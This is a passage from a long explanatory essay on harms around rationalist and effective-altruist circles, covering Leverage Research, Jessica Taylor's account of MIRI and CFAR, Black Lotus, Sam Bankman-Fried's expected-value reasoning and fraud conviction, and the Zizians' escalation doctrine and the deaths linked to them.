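In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published a long essay about her time at Leverage. Laurenson quotes her describing months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and says she prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues. Curzi also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Leverage Research had already answered the anonymous post that September. It defended its information policy as a precaution against the misuse of research, but acknowledged that the policy had made ordinary conversations with outsiders harder than intended. It confirmed that Anders had had three long-term relationships with women who worked for Leverage or its affiliates, and called the relationships consensual. Anders told Laurenson in 2024 that a secret affair with one colleague while he was involved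 with another was "the worst thing I've done". He also said that his own reasoning had suffered during the experiments.

Nobody in these exchanges seems to deny the shared housing, the secrecy, the bodywork or the talk of demons. The participants disagree about how much pressure members were under and how badly members were hurt.

| Question | Critical account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did paid staff have to undergo charting? | The anonymous post says Leverage expected it, and that the "trainer" was both manager and therapist | Leverage says charting was always voluntary |
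| Did the information policy silence people? | The anonymous post reports a stern reprimand for starting an unrelated personal blog | Leverage says that, as Anders recalls, it never refused permission to publish ordinary personal information |
| Did anyone have a psychotic break? | Curzi believed at least one person did | The person she most likely meant denies it, and their boss says they worked normally |
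| Did staff hold séances? | Curzi says they did | Some colleagues say they used the word but that she misrepresented the activity |

Both sides may be right about whether charting was optional. After Leverage replied, one reader objected that individual trainers created a strong expectation whatever the stated policy was, and it is hard to refuse an optional session with the person who assesses your work. Laurenson looked into the alleged psychotic break and found little evidence for it. Curzi's description of her own fear is harder to dispute, and the accounts of Barnett, Dama and Crotteau support it.

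Anders ran an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the challenges of a "complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project" and of psychological self-improvement in general. Crotteau and Dama took part in the inquiry and think it whitewashed what happened. However, in a description of the organisation, Leverage Research lists separating work from personal lives among the changes it made after 2019, and so concedes part of the critics' case.

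### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Some rationalists took Curzi's essay as evidence that Leverage was an exception. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around those two organisations at about the same time.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017, after taking psychedelics in an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she hardly moved for fear of hurting someone. She says at least three other people in the same social circle also went into psychiatric hospitals.

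She connects her delusions with MIRI's secrecy about AI. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might make it come sooner. She suggests it was not so surprising that she came to believe her thoughts could help destroy the world, after more than a year of being told that a blog post might do so.

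This plausibly explains what her delusions were about, but it explains their cause less well, since she had also taken psychedelics and thousands of people work under secrecy rules without becoming psychotic. Taylor concedes that some of the people in her cases worked for neither MIRI nor CFAR, which makes it hard to hold either organisation responsible. She thinks Leverage handled its strange ideas better, because its staff could discuss them openly, whereas people around MIRI who raised such ideas were told they were crazy. Others who knew several of these organisations thought Leverage was clearly worse. The visitor of 2014 gave Leverage about nine out of ten for distorting people's sense of reality, and gave none of the others, including MIRI and CFAR, more than seven.

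### Differences within Leverage, and Black Lotus

Leverage's research groups had the same founder and funders and much the same recruits, but they turned out very differently. Brennan's interviewees said groups with practical goals tended to work better. One of these groups developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve, which still exists. The groups that used Connection Theory in ten-hour "debugging" sessions had a reputation as cultish even inside Leverage.

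The comparison suggests that what people did all day mattered more than who had founded the organisation. People building a currency could find out whether it worked, while people in a debugging session could always find something else wrong with somebody. But the groups also differed in who joined them, because people who disliked introspection could choose practical work, and Leverage tended to move people who were doing badly to another group instead of letting them go. Nevin Freeman, who asked for the test with the wall, spent most of that period on the cryptocurrency, and his doubts may have led to that choice or resulted from it.

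Interviewees who had been at Leverage told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks from sessions in which she had been the subject. Oneida's members also took turns as critic and subject, but a session there ended when the critics had finished speaking. At Leverage, Anders still had more power than anyone else. Many staff believed that his romantic relationships affected how he distributed money and other resources, and according to Crotteau, he overruled the clearest warning about bodywork.

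Black Lotus, a rationalist group that ran a camp at the Burning Man festival, seems to have depended much more on one man. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught a system based partly on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*, which was supposed to free members from social norms. Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist, and reports allegations that members' sexual boundaries were violated and that members were coerced into taking drugs. One interviewee thought the worst harm was Dill's teaching that all human choices have hidden selfish motives, because it took people a long time to trust anyone again.

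According to Brennan, when a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill consulted several other people and sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If three out of four thought Dill was wrong, the objector heard only from the fourth. Yet one interviewee still cherishes what the camp was like when Dill was away. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, where he found that he was good at running a team of a dozen people.

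Accounts also differ on what other rationalists knew. In the LessWrong discussion of Curzi's essay, one commenter repeated an allegation that CFAR's leaders had known about Dill's conduct and tolerated it. Another replied that CFAR had publicly denied this, saying it acted as soon as it found out but should have noticed earlier.

Brennan says that Dill persuaded some followers with the consequentialist argument that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, so they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to make him well. This argument justifies any sacrifice if the promised good is large enough, and his followers could not check the promise because he had not yet recovered. When their help failed to cure him, the argument implied that they should give more.

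## FTX and the argument from expected value

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had moved billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, said he had gone into business to give his money away, and he had argued publicly that someone who wants to do good should gamble. FTX's customers, unlike the followers Brent Dill had to persuade to make sacrifices, never agreed to take part in a plan to improve the world.

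### Why a donor might gamble

Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who measures results by everyone's total well-being. He set out his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises effective altruists on their careers. It went roughly like this:

1. Doing more good never becomes less worthwhile because you have already done some.
2. The world's problems are so big that a donor could probably give away at least $100 billion before running out of good ways to spend it.
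3. So money given away does good roughly in proportion to its amount.
4. So a donor should be neutral to risk and care only about the expected value of what he gives.
5. So he should take bets that a prudent person would refuse.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the example of staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. He said this would be madness for someone spending the money on himself, because a second $10 billion would hardly improve his life, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

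Sam Bankman-Fried said he had founded FTX on an expected-value calculation. He gave it a 20% chance of any success, and nobody else at the company was as hopeful. But the big exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, so even a 20% chance had a high expected value.

The third step is the weakest. Donors tend to fund the best projects first, so later money does less good. Effective altruists commonly assume that returns within a field are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the field's budget adds the same amount of good. Suppose other donors have given a field $10 billion. If Wiblin's altruist gives his $10 billion, the field has $20 billion. If he gambles first, it ends up with either $30 billion or $10 billion. On a logarithmic scale, that is as good as a certain $17.3 billion. The gamble is worth a sure gift of $7.3 billion, so he should give his $10 billion without gambling.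 If others had given $100 billion, the gamble would be worth about $9.5 billion, and he would lose little by ignoring the risk.

Risk neutrality suits a donor who supplies a small share of a field's money. Wiblin introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to projects meant to benefit the far future, so the argument for risk neutrality applied less to him than to almost anyone else.

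The argument also treats zero as the worst outcome. That may be right for someone gambling his own fortune, but someone gambling his customers' deposits can leave other people much poorer. Bankman-Fried knew that a strategy like his could end badly. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful". But he told Wiblin there was under a 10% chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion.

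### Doubling the Earth

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen tested how far Bankman-Fried would take risk neutrality. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

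Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise people might have colonised the second one anyway. He then accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence. (The St. Petersburg paradox is about a coin game with an infinite expected payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play.) Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

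Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, but everything survives only if the player wins every round.

| Rounds | Earths if the player wins them all | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but all of the expected value comes from one outcome with a probability of about 1 in 840. A risk-neutral player would carry on, because playing another round always has a 2% higher expected value than stopping. However, a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. A defender of risk neutrality can correctly reply that no one plays forever, and that the expected value after any fixed number of rounds is higher than at the start, but this gives the player no reason to stop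 at any particular round.

In a prison interview in November 2026, Bankman-Fried said he would turn down a real-world version of the bet. According to Shapira, in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s P(Doom) REVEALED!*, his reason was that winning might only get humanity somewhere good a little faster, whereas losing would be permanent. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind about risk. If a win adds much less than a second Earth, the bet has a negative expected value, and a risk-neutral person would refuse it too.

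### The Kelly criterion

The Kelly criterion, published in 1956 by John Kelly of Bell Labs, is a well-known rule among gamblers and investors for how much to stake on a favourable bet. The rule is to stake the fraction of your wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximizing its expected logarithm.

Someone who stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth at even odds multiplies it by 1 + *f* if she wins and by 1 − *f* if she loses. With a 51% chance of winning, her average logarithmic growth per round is

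0.51 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* is 0.02, so she should stake 2%. Her wealth will then typically grow by about 0.02% a round and take nearly 3,500 rounds to double. If she regularly stakes more than about 4%, it will typically shrink, even though every bet is in her favour. If she stakes everything, she is ruined the first time she loses. Cowen's game doesn't allow a partial stake, and a Kelly bettor who had to choose between staking everything and staking nothing would refuse to play.

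The Kelly criterion maximizes the growth of a typical fortune, while a risk-neutral person wants the highest average across all possible outcomes, including very unlikely ones. Bankman-Fried could therefore reject the criterion without making a mathematical error. Over ten rounds, a Kelly bettor raises her expected wealth by about 0.4%, compared with 22% for someone who stakes everything each time. The Kelly bettor will almost certainly be richer in the long run, but that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average. To show that Bankman-Fried is wrong, a critic needs a separate reason to think that extra money, or extra good, matters less the more of it there is.

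In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried rejected the Kelly rule for sizing bets. He discussed a bet on which a Kelly bettor with $100,000 would stake about $10,000, and said he would stake more like $50,000 because the value he put on money was closer to linear than logarithmic. The disagreement is therefore about whether donations do good in proportion to their size.

### Fanaticism in decision theory

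Anyone who ranks options by expected value, and thinks there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, has to accept what decision theorists call fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain modest good if the outcome is good enough. For example, they must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives to saving one life for certain, because the gamble saves two lives in expectation and the certain option saves one.

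Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to reject. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. That seems a good trade. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die today.

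Beckstead and Thomas argue that there are only three ways to respond, and that each has an unpleasant consequence.

- **Recklessness:** you accept every trade and so give up a sure year for almost no chance of anything. This is fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** you refuse at some point. You then have to say that, beyond that point, no increase in the prize, however enormous, could make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning.
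- **Denying transitivity:** you say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. "Better than" then no longer gives you a consistent ranking, and someone could lead you round in a circle, charging a fee for each swap.

Timidity probably attracts the most people, but Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) tries to show that it has serious drawbacks. One timid view is that the total value of the world levels off, so each extra happy life adds less when there are already many. But then the value of a risky plan to save lives today could depend on how many people lived well in the ancient Indus Valley, whom nobody can now affect. Someone choosing between two charities might need to research ancient history first. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or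 let tiny differences in probability reverse their judgments. He thinks accepting fanaticism is less bad than accepting these results.

His conclusion is about which option is better. It does not settle whether people may do anything to bring that option about, so someone could accept it and still treat "do not steal" as a side constraint.

The debate applies to endless rounds of Cowen's game but not to most of Bankman-Fried's business decisions. A 20% chance of building a successful exchange isn't tiny, and someone who rejected fanaticism could have founded FTX based on the same calculation. Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation, but in their paper he and Thomas describe the problems with recklessness as well as with avoiding it, and they don't advise anyone to be reckless.

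### What the trial showed

Customers deposited money with FTX to buy and sell cryptocurrency, and FTX promised to keep it safe. Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, testified that he had changed its software on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda, unlike other customers, could withdraw far more than it had deposited. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and lenders wanted their money back, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, said she prepared seven versions of its balance sheet that June, and that he chose to show lenders one that hid its borrowing from FTX.

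Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. Utilitarians usually defend such rules by arguing that lies destroy trust and that people who decide case by case misjudge in their own favour. By her account, Bankman-Fried knew these arguments and dismissed them. She said that hearing his view made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

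Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so it was in her interest to blame Bankman-Fried's influence. But her account fits what he told Cowen before the collapse. When Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he was unwilling to accept, Bankman-Fried said he would not "quite give you a limit" and began talking about the problems of infinite value.

Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. He admitted mistakes but denied stealing. On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted him on all seven counts, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan estimated that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (Associated Press, 2026). Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly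 committed perjury on the witness stand.

At the sentencing, Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as someone who would stake the survival of life on earth on a coin flip. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, connects the remark with his own interview of Bankman-Fried, though Ellison had also described such a coin flip in court. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew what he did was wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", which would mean he also misjudged the expected value of the fraud.

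Bankman-Fried mainly argued on appeal that Kaplan had kept him from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. On 12 June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument. They held that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) quotes his petition's claim that customers have since been repaid "with substantial interest", and adds that he considers the forfeiture an unconstitutionally excessive fine. He was still waiting for the court and hoping for a presidential pardon on 20 October, when he said in an interview for The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* that FTX had been a legitimate business that suffered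 a run on the bank.

One of his bets made a large profit. Alameda paid $500 million for nearly 14% of the AI company Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder* cites a Financial Times estimate that, even after dilution, the stake could have been worth about $37 billion when Anthropic went public. This doesn't justify using customers' money, because they carried the risk of losing it without any claim on the profit. The estate also repaid them at November 2022 prices, so they missed the later rise in cryptocurrencies.

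### Was the ethics a cover?

Another reading is that this was ordinary fraud, and that talk of doing good helped Bankman-Fried win trust. The best evidence for it comes from messages he exchanged, a few days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who knew him through effective altruism. When she asked whether the ethics had been mostly a front, he answered that a lot of it was, but not all. When she remarked that he had been good at talking about ethics, he said he had to be, because reputations were partly made of it, and called it a "dumb game". After Vox published the exchange, he said he had thought he was writing to a friend, and later that he had been referring to companies' efforts to look virtuous.

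The messages are weaker evidence than they seem. He wrote them just after his reputation collapsed, when he might have preferred to look like a cynic rather than a believer who had ruined his own cause. His spending doesn't settle whether he was sincere either. He told Wiblin he had given away between $50 million and $100 million, a small fraction of the $8 billion his customers lost. But a sincere risk-neutral donor might also give little at first and keep betting the rest. The appeal judges found that he spent customers' funds on property, political contributions and investments. Property looks like self-interest, but an altruist might think the other two were the best way to change the world.

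Fraud like that at FTX can happen without a moral theory. Many fraudsters have covered a shortfall with other people's money and lied about it because they feared being found out and hoped the market would recover. The theory better explains why Alameda's shortfall was so large, since Bankman-Fried had argued for years that caution was a mistake for someone in his position. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, the theory also weakened the rule that might have stopped the two of them from using deposits to cover the shortfall. It can't have been enough on its own, because many effective altruists accepted much the same argument about risk and did not steal.

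### Principles and warnings

Effective altruists replied that their published principles had always ruled out such conduct. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had encouraged Bankman-Fried as a student to earn money in order to give it away. In *What We Owe the Future*, published about three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that naive calculations that justify doing harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice. In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who ran one of the movement's largest funders, warned that trying to maximize any one thing is dangerous, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation to keep it safe.

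These statements are evidence that the movement did not endorse fraud. But "almost never" allows exceptions, and someone whom everyone treats as exceptional may well think they apply to him. 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as a model of ambitious altruism, though after the collapse it added a notice to the interview saying that it no longer did. Wiblin had told listeners that he didn't doubt Bankman-Fried would give his money away, partly because he had no interest in fast cars or yachts. His lack of interest in luxuries suggested that he would not keep the money for himself, but it had no bearing on whether he was getting it honestly.

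Critics also say that the movement's leaders ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried. In 2018, the year before FTX opened, several senior people at Alameda, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, tried to force him out. They failed, and left with a large part of the staff. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had told leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless in business. The movement continued to accept his money and praise him.

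The leaders' defence is that these complaints were about how Bankman-Fried managed a small trading firm, and that nobody could have inferred from them that he would take customers' deposits from an exchange that did not yet exist. A law firm hired by the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. But complaints of dishonesty from former partners would make most investors check the accounts, and a movement that planned to spend billions of his dollars had at least as much reason to check. The departures probably also mattered inside Alameda, because they removed the colleagues who had stood up to him once, and by 2022 the people he asked to move the money were mostly those who had stayed.

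## The Zizians, 2016–2026

The Zizians are a small group who broke with the rationalist community in California and combine veganism, anarchism and decision theory. Most of them are transgender or non-binary. Investigators have linked them to six deaths since 2022. Two of the dead were members of the group; a landlord shot one, and the other was shot in a gunfight with border agents. No court has yet decided who is guilty of any of the killings.

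The Zizians are named after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer whose blog set out many of their ideas. A rationalist coined the name in an anonymous post that called them a cult. The people it refers to reject it and say they have no leader and aren't a group, so any list of members is partly guesswork.

The Zizians were interested in a theory of how to act when other people can predict what you will do, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried reasoned about bets, where the odds don't depend on who is betting. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded from the theory that they should always escalate when threatened, and people died because of that conclusion.

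### The boats and the break with the rationalists

LaSota graduated from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA and left a master's course unfinished. In 2016 she moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists whose writing she had read online. She took the name Ziz from a character in the web serial *Worm*.

Housing was expensive, so LaSota and some friends lived on sailboats in Berkeley. In 2017 she began recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. The group bought a Second World War tugboat and sailed it from Alaska, but they couldn't keep up with the repairs and eventually abandoned it. Some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks. Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbour, let them live on a plot he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco.

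LaSota came into conflict with the rationalist organisations CFAR and MIRI. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. LaSota and her friends accused both organisations of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animals in their plans for safe AI.

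In November 2019 LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others protested at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County, some in robes and masks. A group of children was at the site for another event. After an emergency call, the police wrongly believed that the protesters had guns. The police arrested all four, then sent in a SWAT team to evacuate the retreat because they thought there was a fifth protester with a hatchet, who turned out to be a maintenance worker. The protesters accused CFAR employees of making a false report to set the police on them. They also sued the county, alleging that officers had used excessive force, withheld medication and mocked them for being transgender, but a court dismissed the lawsuit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges.

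### Six deaths

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lind's tenants allegedly stopped paying rent and put locks on trailers meant for other people. Lind sued them. After one of them allegedly brandished a knife at him, he started carrying a pistol.

In August 2022 LaSota staged a boating accident, and Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned. On 15 November Lind, who was eighty, went to look at a water leak on his property. By his own account, several people hit him on the head, stabbed him about fifty times and ran a sword through him. He lost the sight of one eye. He shot two of the people there, killing Borhanian and wounding the other.

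Six weeks later, on 31 December 2022, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, had become friends with LaSota that year. In January 2023, police looking for the weapon found LaSota alive in a Philadelphia hotel. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with their investigation. A court released her on bail, and by December she had stopped attending hearings.

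On 17 January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo. Lind was due to testify against two people charged over the 2022 attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with the murder and allege that he killed Lind to stop him testifying.

Three days later, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in northern Vermont to check the immigration status of its owner, Ophelia Bauckholt. Bauckholt was a German who had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York. Her visa was still valid, but an official database apparently showed that it had expired. Teresa Youngblut was with her. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reports that authorities had been watching the two for several days, after a hotel employee saw them with guns and black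 tactical gear on. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland and Bauckholt died, and Youngblut was wounded.

### Where the cases stand

| Event | Who faces charges | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind and death of Borhanian, November 2022 | Two associates, for Borhanian's murder | Trial set for January 2027 |
| Killing of the Zajkos, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko, for first-degree murder | Charged on 24 June 2026 |
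| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, for murder | Awaiting trial |
| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, for murder | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Guns found in Maryland, February 2025 | Ziz LaSota, for possessing firearms as a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in early 2027 |

The California defendants are charged with Borhanian's murder although Lind fired the shot that killed him. Under California law, people who commit a violent crime can be guilty of murder if it provokes the victim into killing somebody, and prosecutors argue that the attack forced Lind to defend himself. The trial has been slow to start because one defendant was medically unfit. The Vermont case is also moving slowly. In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in the case for over a year, about which evidence the two sides must share.

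Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. In February 2025 a landowner in Frostburg, Maryland, found her, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank living in box trucks on his property, and police arrested all three. Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont of lying on her application to buy the gun that killed Maland. LaSota's federal indictment lists a .50 calibre rifle, a handgun and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. In *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (2025) gave the maximum sentence as 15 years and noted that an indictment is merely an allegation.

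LaSota argued that the law against armed fugitives violated her right to bear arms, because the charges she had fled were non-violent and mostly minor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026) excerpts Judge James Bredar's ruling of 5 March 2026, which rejected her argument and held that Congress may treat all fugitives as dangerous without examining each one. A week later, Bredar ordered a review of whether she was mentally fit for trial at her lawyer's request, according to AP's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group*. The lawyer said LaSota couldn't follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring.

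The case has since resumed. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November that LaSota would represent herself. Bredar told her she was making a big mistake. He has presumably found her competent, because a defendant who isn't competent can't waive her right to a lawyer.

On 21 October, LaSota's lawyer asked the court to release her, arguing that she had already spent about 20 months in custody and would probably get only 15 to 21 months if convicted. Andy Ngo describes the request in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* but reports no ruling on it. Ngo has written a hostile book about the group and counts eight deaths where most outlets count six. LaSota was still in custody at the November hearing. Ngo gives the trial date as 8 March 2027, while Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține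 că este abuzat în închisoare*, puts it in late January.

### Animals, hemispheres and sleep

LaSota and her friends called themselves vegan anarchotranshumanists. (Transhumanists want to use technology to free people from biological limits such as ageing.) They believed that animals' suffering matters as much as people's. If so, slaughterhouses are a larger atrocity than any committed against humans, and almost everyone who eats meat takes part in it. On this view, the rationalists were complicit too, because they wanted AI to be safe for humans and gave little thought to what it might do to animals.

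People can hold this view without hurting anyone. Brennan works as an animal welfare researcher, and many vegans think that most of their neighbours take part in something terrible. Benjamin Lay correctly believed the same about Quaker slaveholders, and he disrupted their meetings in costume. But the belief does make it harder to take advice, because someone who thinks everybody around her tolerates mass murder has little reason to care that they find her behaviour wrong.

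The Banner reports, citing the Associated Press, that LaSota believes the two hemispheres of the brain can operate separately, with different beliefs and different genders. She also thought a hemisphere could be good or evil, so one person might contain both. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy, and the halves can then operate partly separately. In experiments, each can respond to things that the other hasn't seen. But in most people the connection is intact, and nobody has shown that an ordinary brain contains two people.

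The circle tried to apply the theory by sleeping with one hemisphere at a time, as dolphins do. They believed this could "jailbreak" the mind and strengthen their commitment to their cause. People aren't known to be able to sleep this way, so anyone who tried it seriously would mostly have lost sleep. In 2018 a member of the circle died by suicide, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota wrote on her blog that the person had done it incorrectly, and she argued to Salamon that the death showed how effective the technique was. Mori Tsuneo had similarly blamed his victims when his method failed. Both he and LaSota kept their confidence in their methods after deaths that should have weakened it.

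Another technique, called debucketing, was supposed to free people from social constraints so they could pursue their own moral ideals. The circle also adopted the idea of "heroic responsibility" from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A person with heroic responsibility must make sure that things turn out well, and can't excuse herself by saying that she followed the rules or told somebody in charge. Both ideas could help a whistleblower, but a person who has learned to see her ordinary moral reactions as social conditioning, and rules as excuses, has given up the two things most likely to stop her from acting on a bad argument.

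### Timeless decision theory

Decision theorists ask which choice is best, given what a person wants and believes. Under causal decision theory, the most familiar answer, the person should choose the act with the best effects and treat everything the act can't influence as fixed. Yudkowsky set out an alternative, timeless decision theory, in a 2010 paper.

The two theories disagree about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or the closed box plus a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already studied you. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

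Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because the million is either there or not, and the clear box adds $1,000 in either case. But people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty and average $11,000, while people who take only the closed box average $990,000.

Yudkowsky answers that the predictor predicts your choice by working out how you reason. When you decide, you determine what that reasoning concludes, both in your own head and in the predictor's model of you. He argues that you should therefore choose as if you were choosing the policy that others predict, meaning a rule for a whole class of situations, and so be the kind of person who takes one box. Later theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, make the choice of a policy more explicit.

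The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose somebody demands $1,000 to keep an embarrassing photograph private. Once the demand has arrived, paying may well be less bad for you than letting the photograph out. But a blackmailer who could tell in advance that you would never pay would have no reason to ask. So you may do better overall with a policy of never paying, even though it will hurt you if somebody tries anyway. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms use much the same argument, without relying on any new decision theory.

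### From refusing to pay to always escalating

The Zizians' extension of this, as far as it can be reconstructed from Brennan's account, goes roughly like this:

1. I should choose the policy that works out best, given that other people can predict it.
2. People threaten those who give in.
3. People don't threaten those who never give in, because they would gain nothing.
4. So I should never give in, even when resisting costs me far more than the threat is worth.
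5. So whenever anyone threatens me, I should escalate.

The third step depends on numbers. Suppose a person loses 1 by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. If someone known to give in receives *N* threats and someone known to fight receives *M*, the first loses *N* in total and the second loses 100*M*. Fighting is the better policy only if *M* is less than *N*/100, so it has to prevent more than 99% of the threats. A person who would have given in to fifty threats over her lifetime would lose 50 by doing so, and she would lose twice that in a single fight.

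Fighting does worse if some people ignore the policy. Let *q* be the share of threats that come from these people. A fighter still receives at least *qN* threats, so she loses at least 100*qN*. If *q* is above 1%, fighting is the worse policy even if it deters everyone else.

Courts and police officers are mostly in this group. A judge issues a warrant because a defendant has missed a hearing, and a border agent stops a car because a database shows an expired visa. Neither has checked whether the person tends to give in, and neither can easily let people off for being willing to fight. The state usually responds to resistance by sending more officers. LaSota's federal case is a small example. Skipping her hearings made her a fugitive, whatever her reasons, and the government says her guns were illegal because she was a fugitive.

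Looking ready to fight can also attract threats, because other people may notice and prepare for a fight. If the reports are right, a knife led Lind to carry the pistol that killed Borhanian, and the Zizians' guns and tactical gear in Vermont led a hotel employee to call the police.

The fifth step has a separate problem, because refusing to give in is different from attacking. The theory requires only refusal, since a blackmailer gains nothing from someone who ignores him. It also applies only to threats that people make because they expect them to work. A landlord who sues for unpaid rent would want the money or his property back however stubborn his tenants were.

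Rationalists have objected that the Zizians misread the theory, and Brennan calls their version obscure and unusual. The theory's own principle supports the objection. If both sides in a quarrel reason alike, whoever escalates should expect the other to do the same, and both lose 100. A person choosing a policy for everyone who thinks as she does would therefore not choose escalation.

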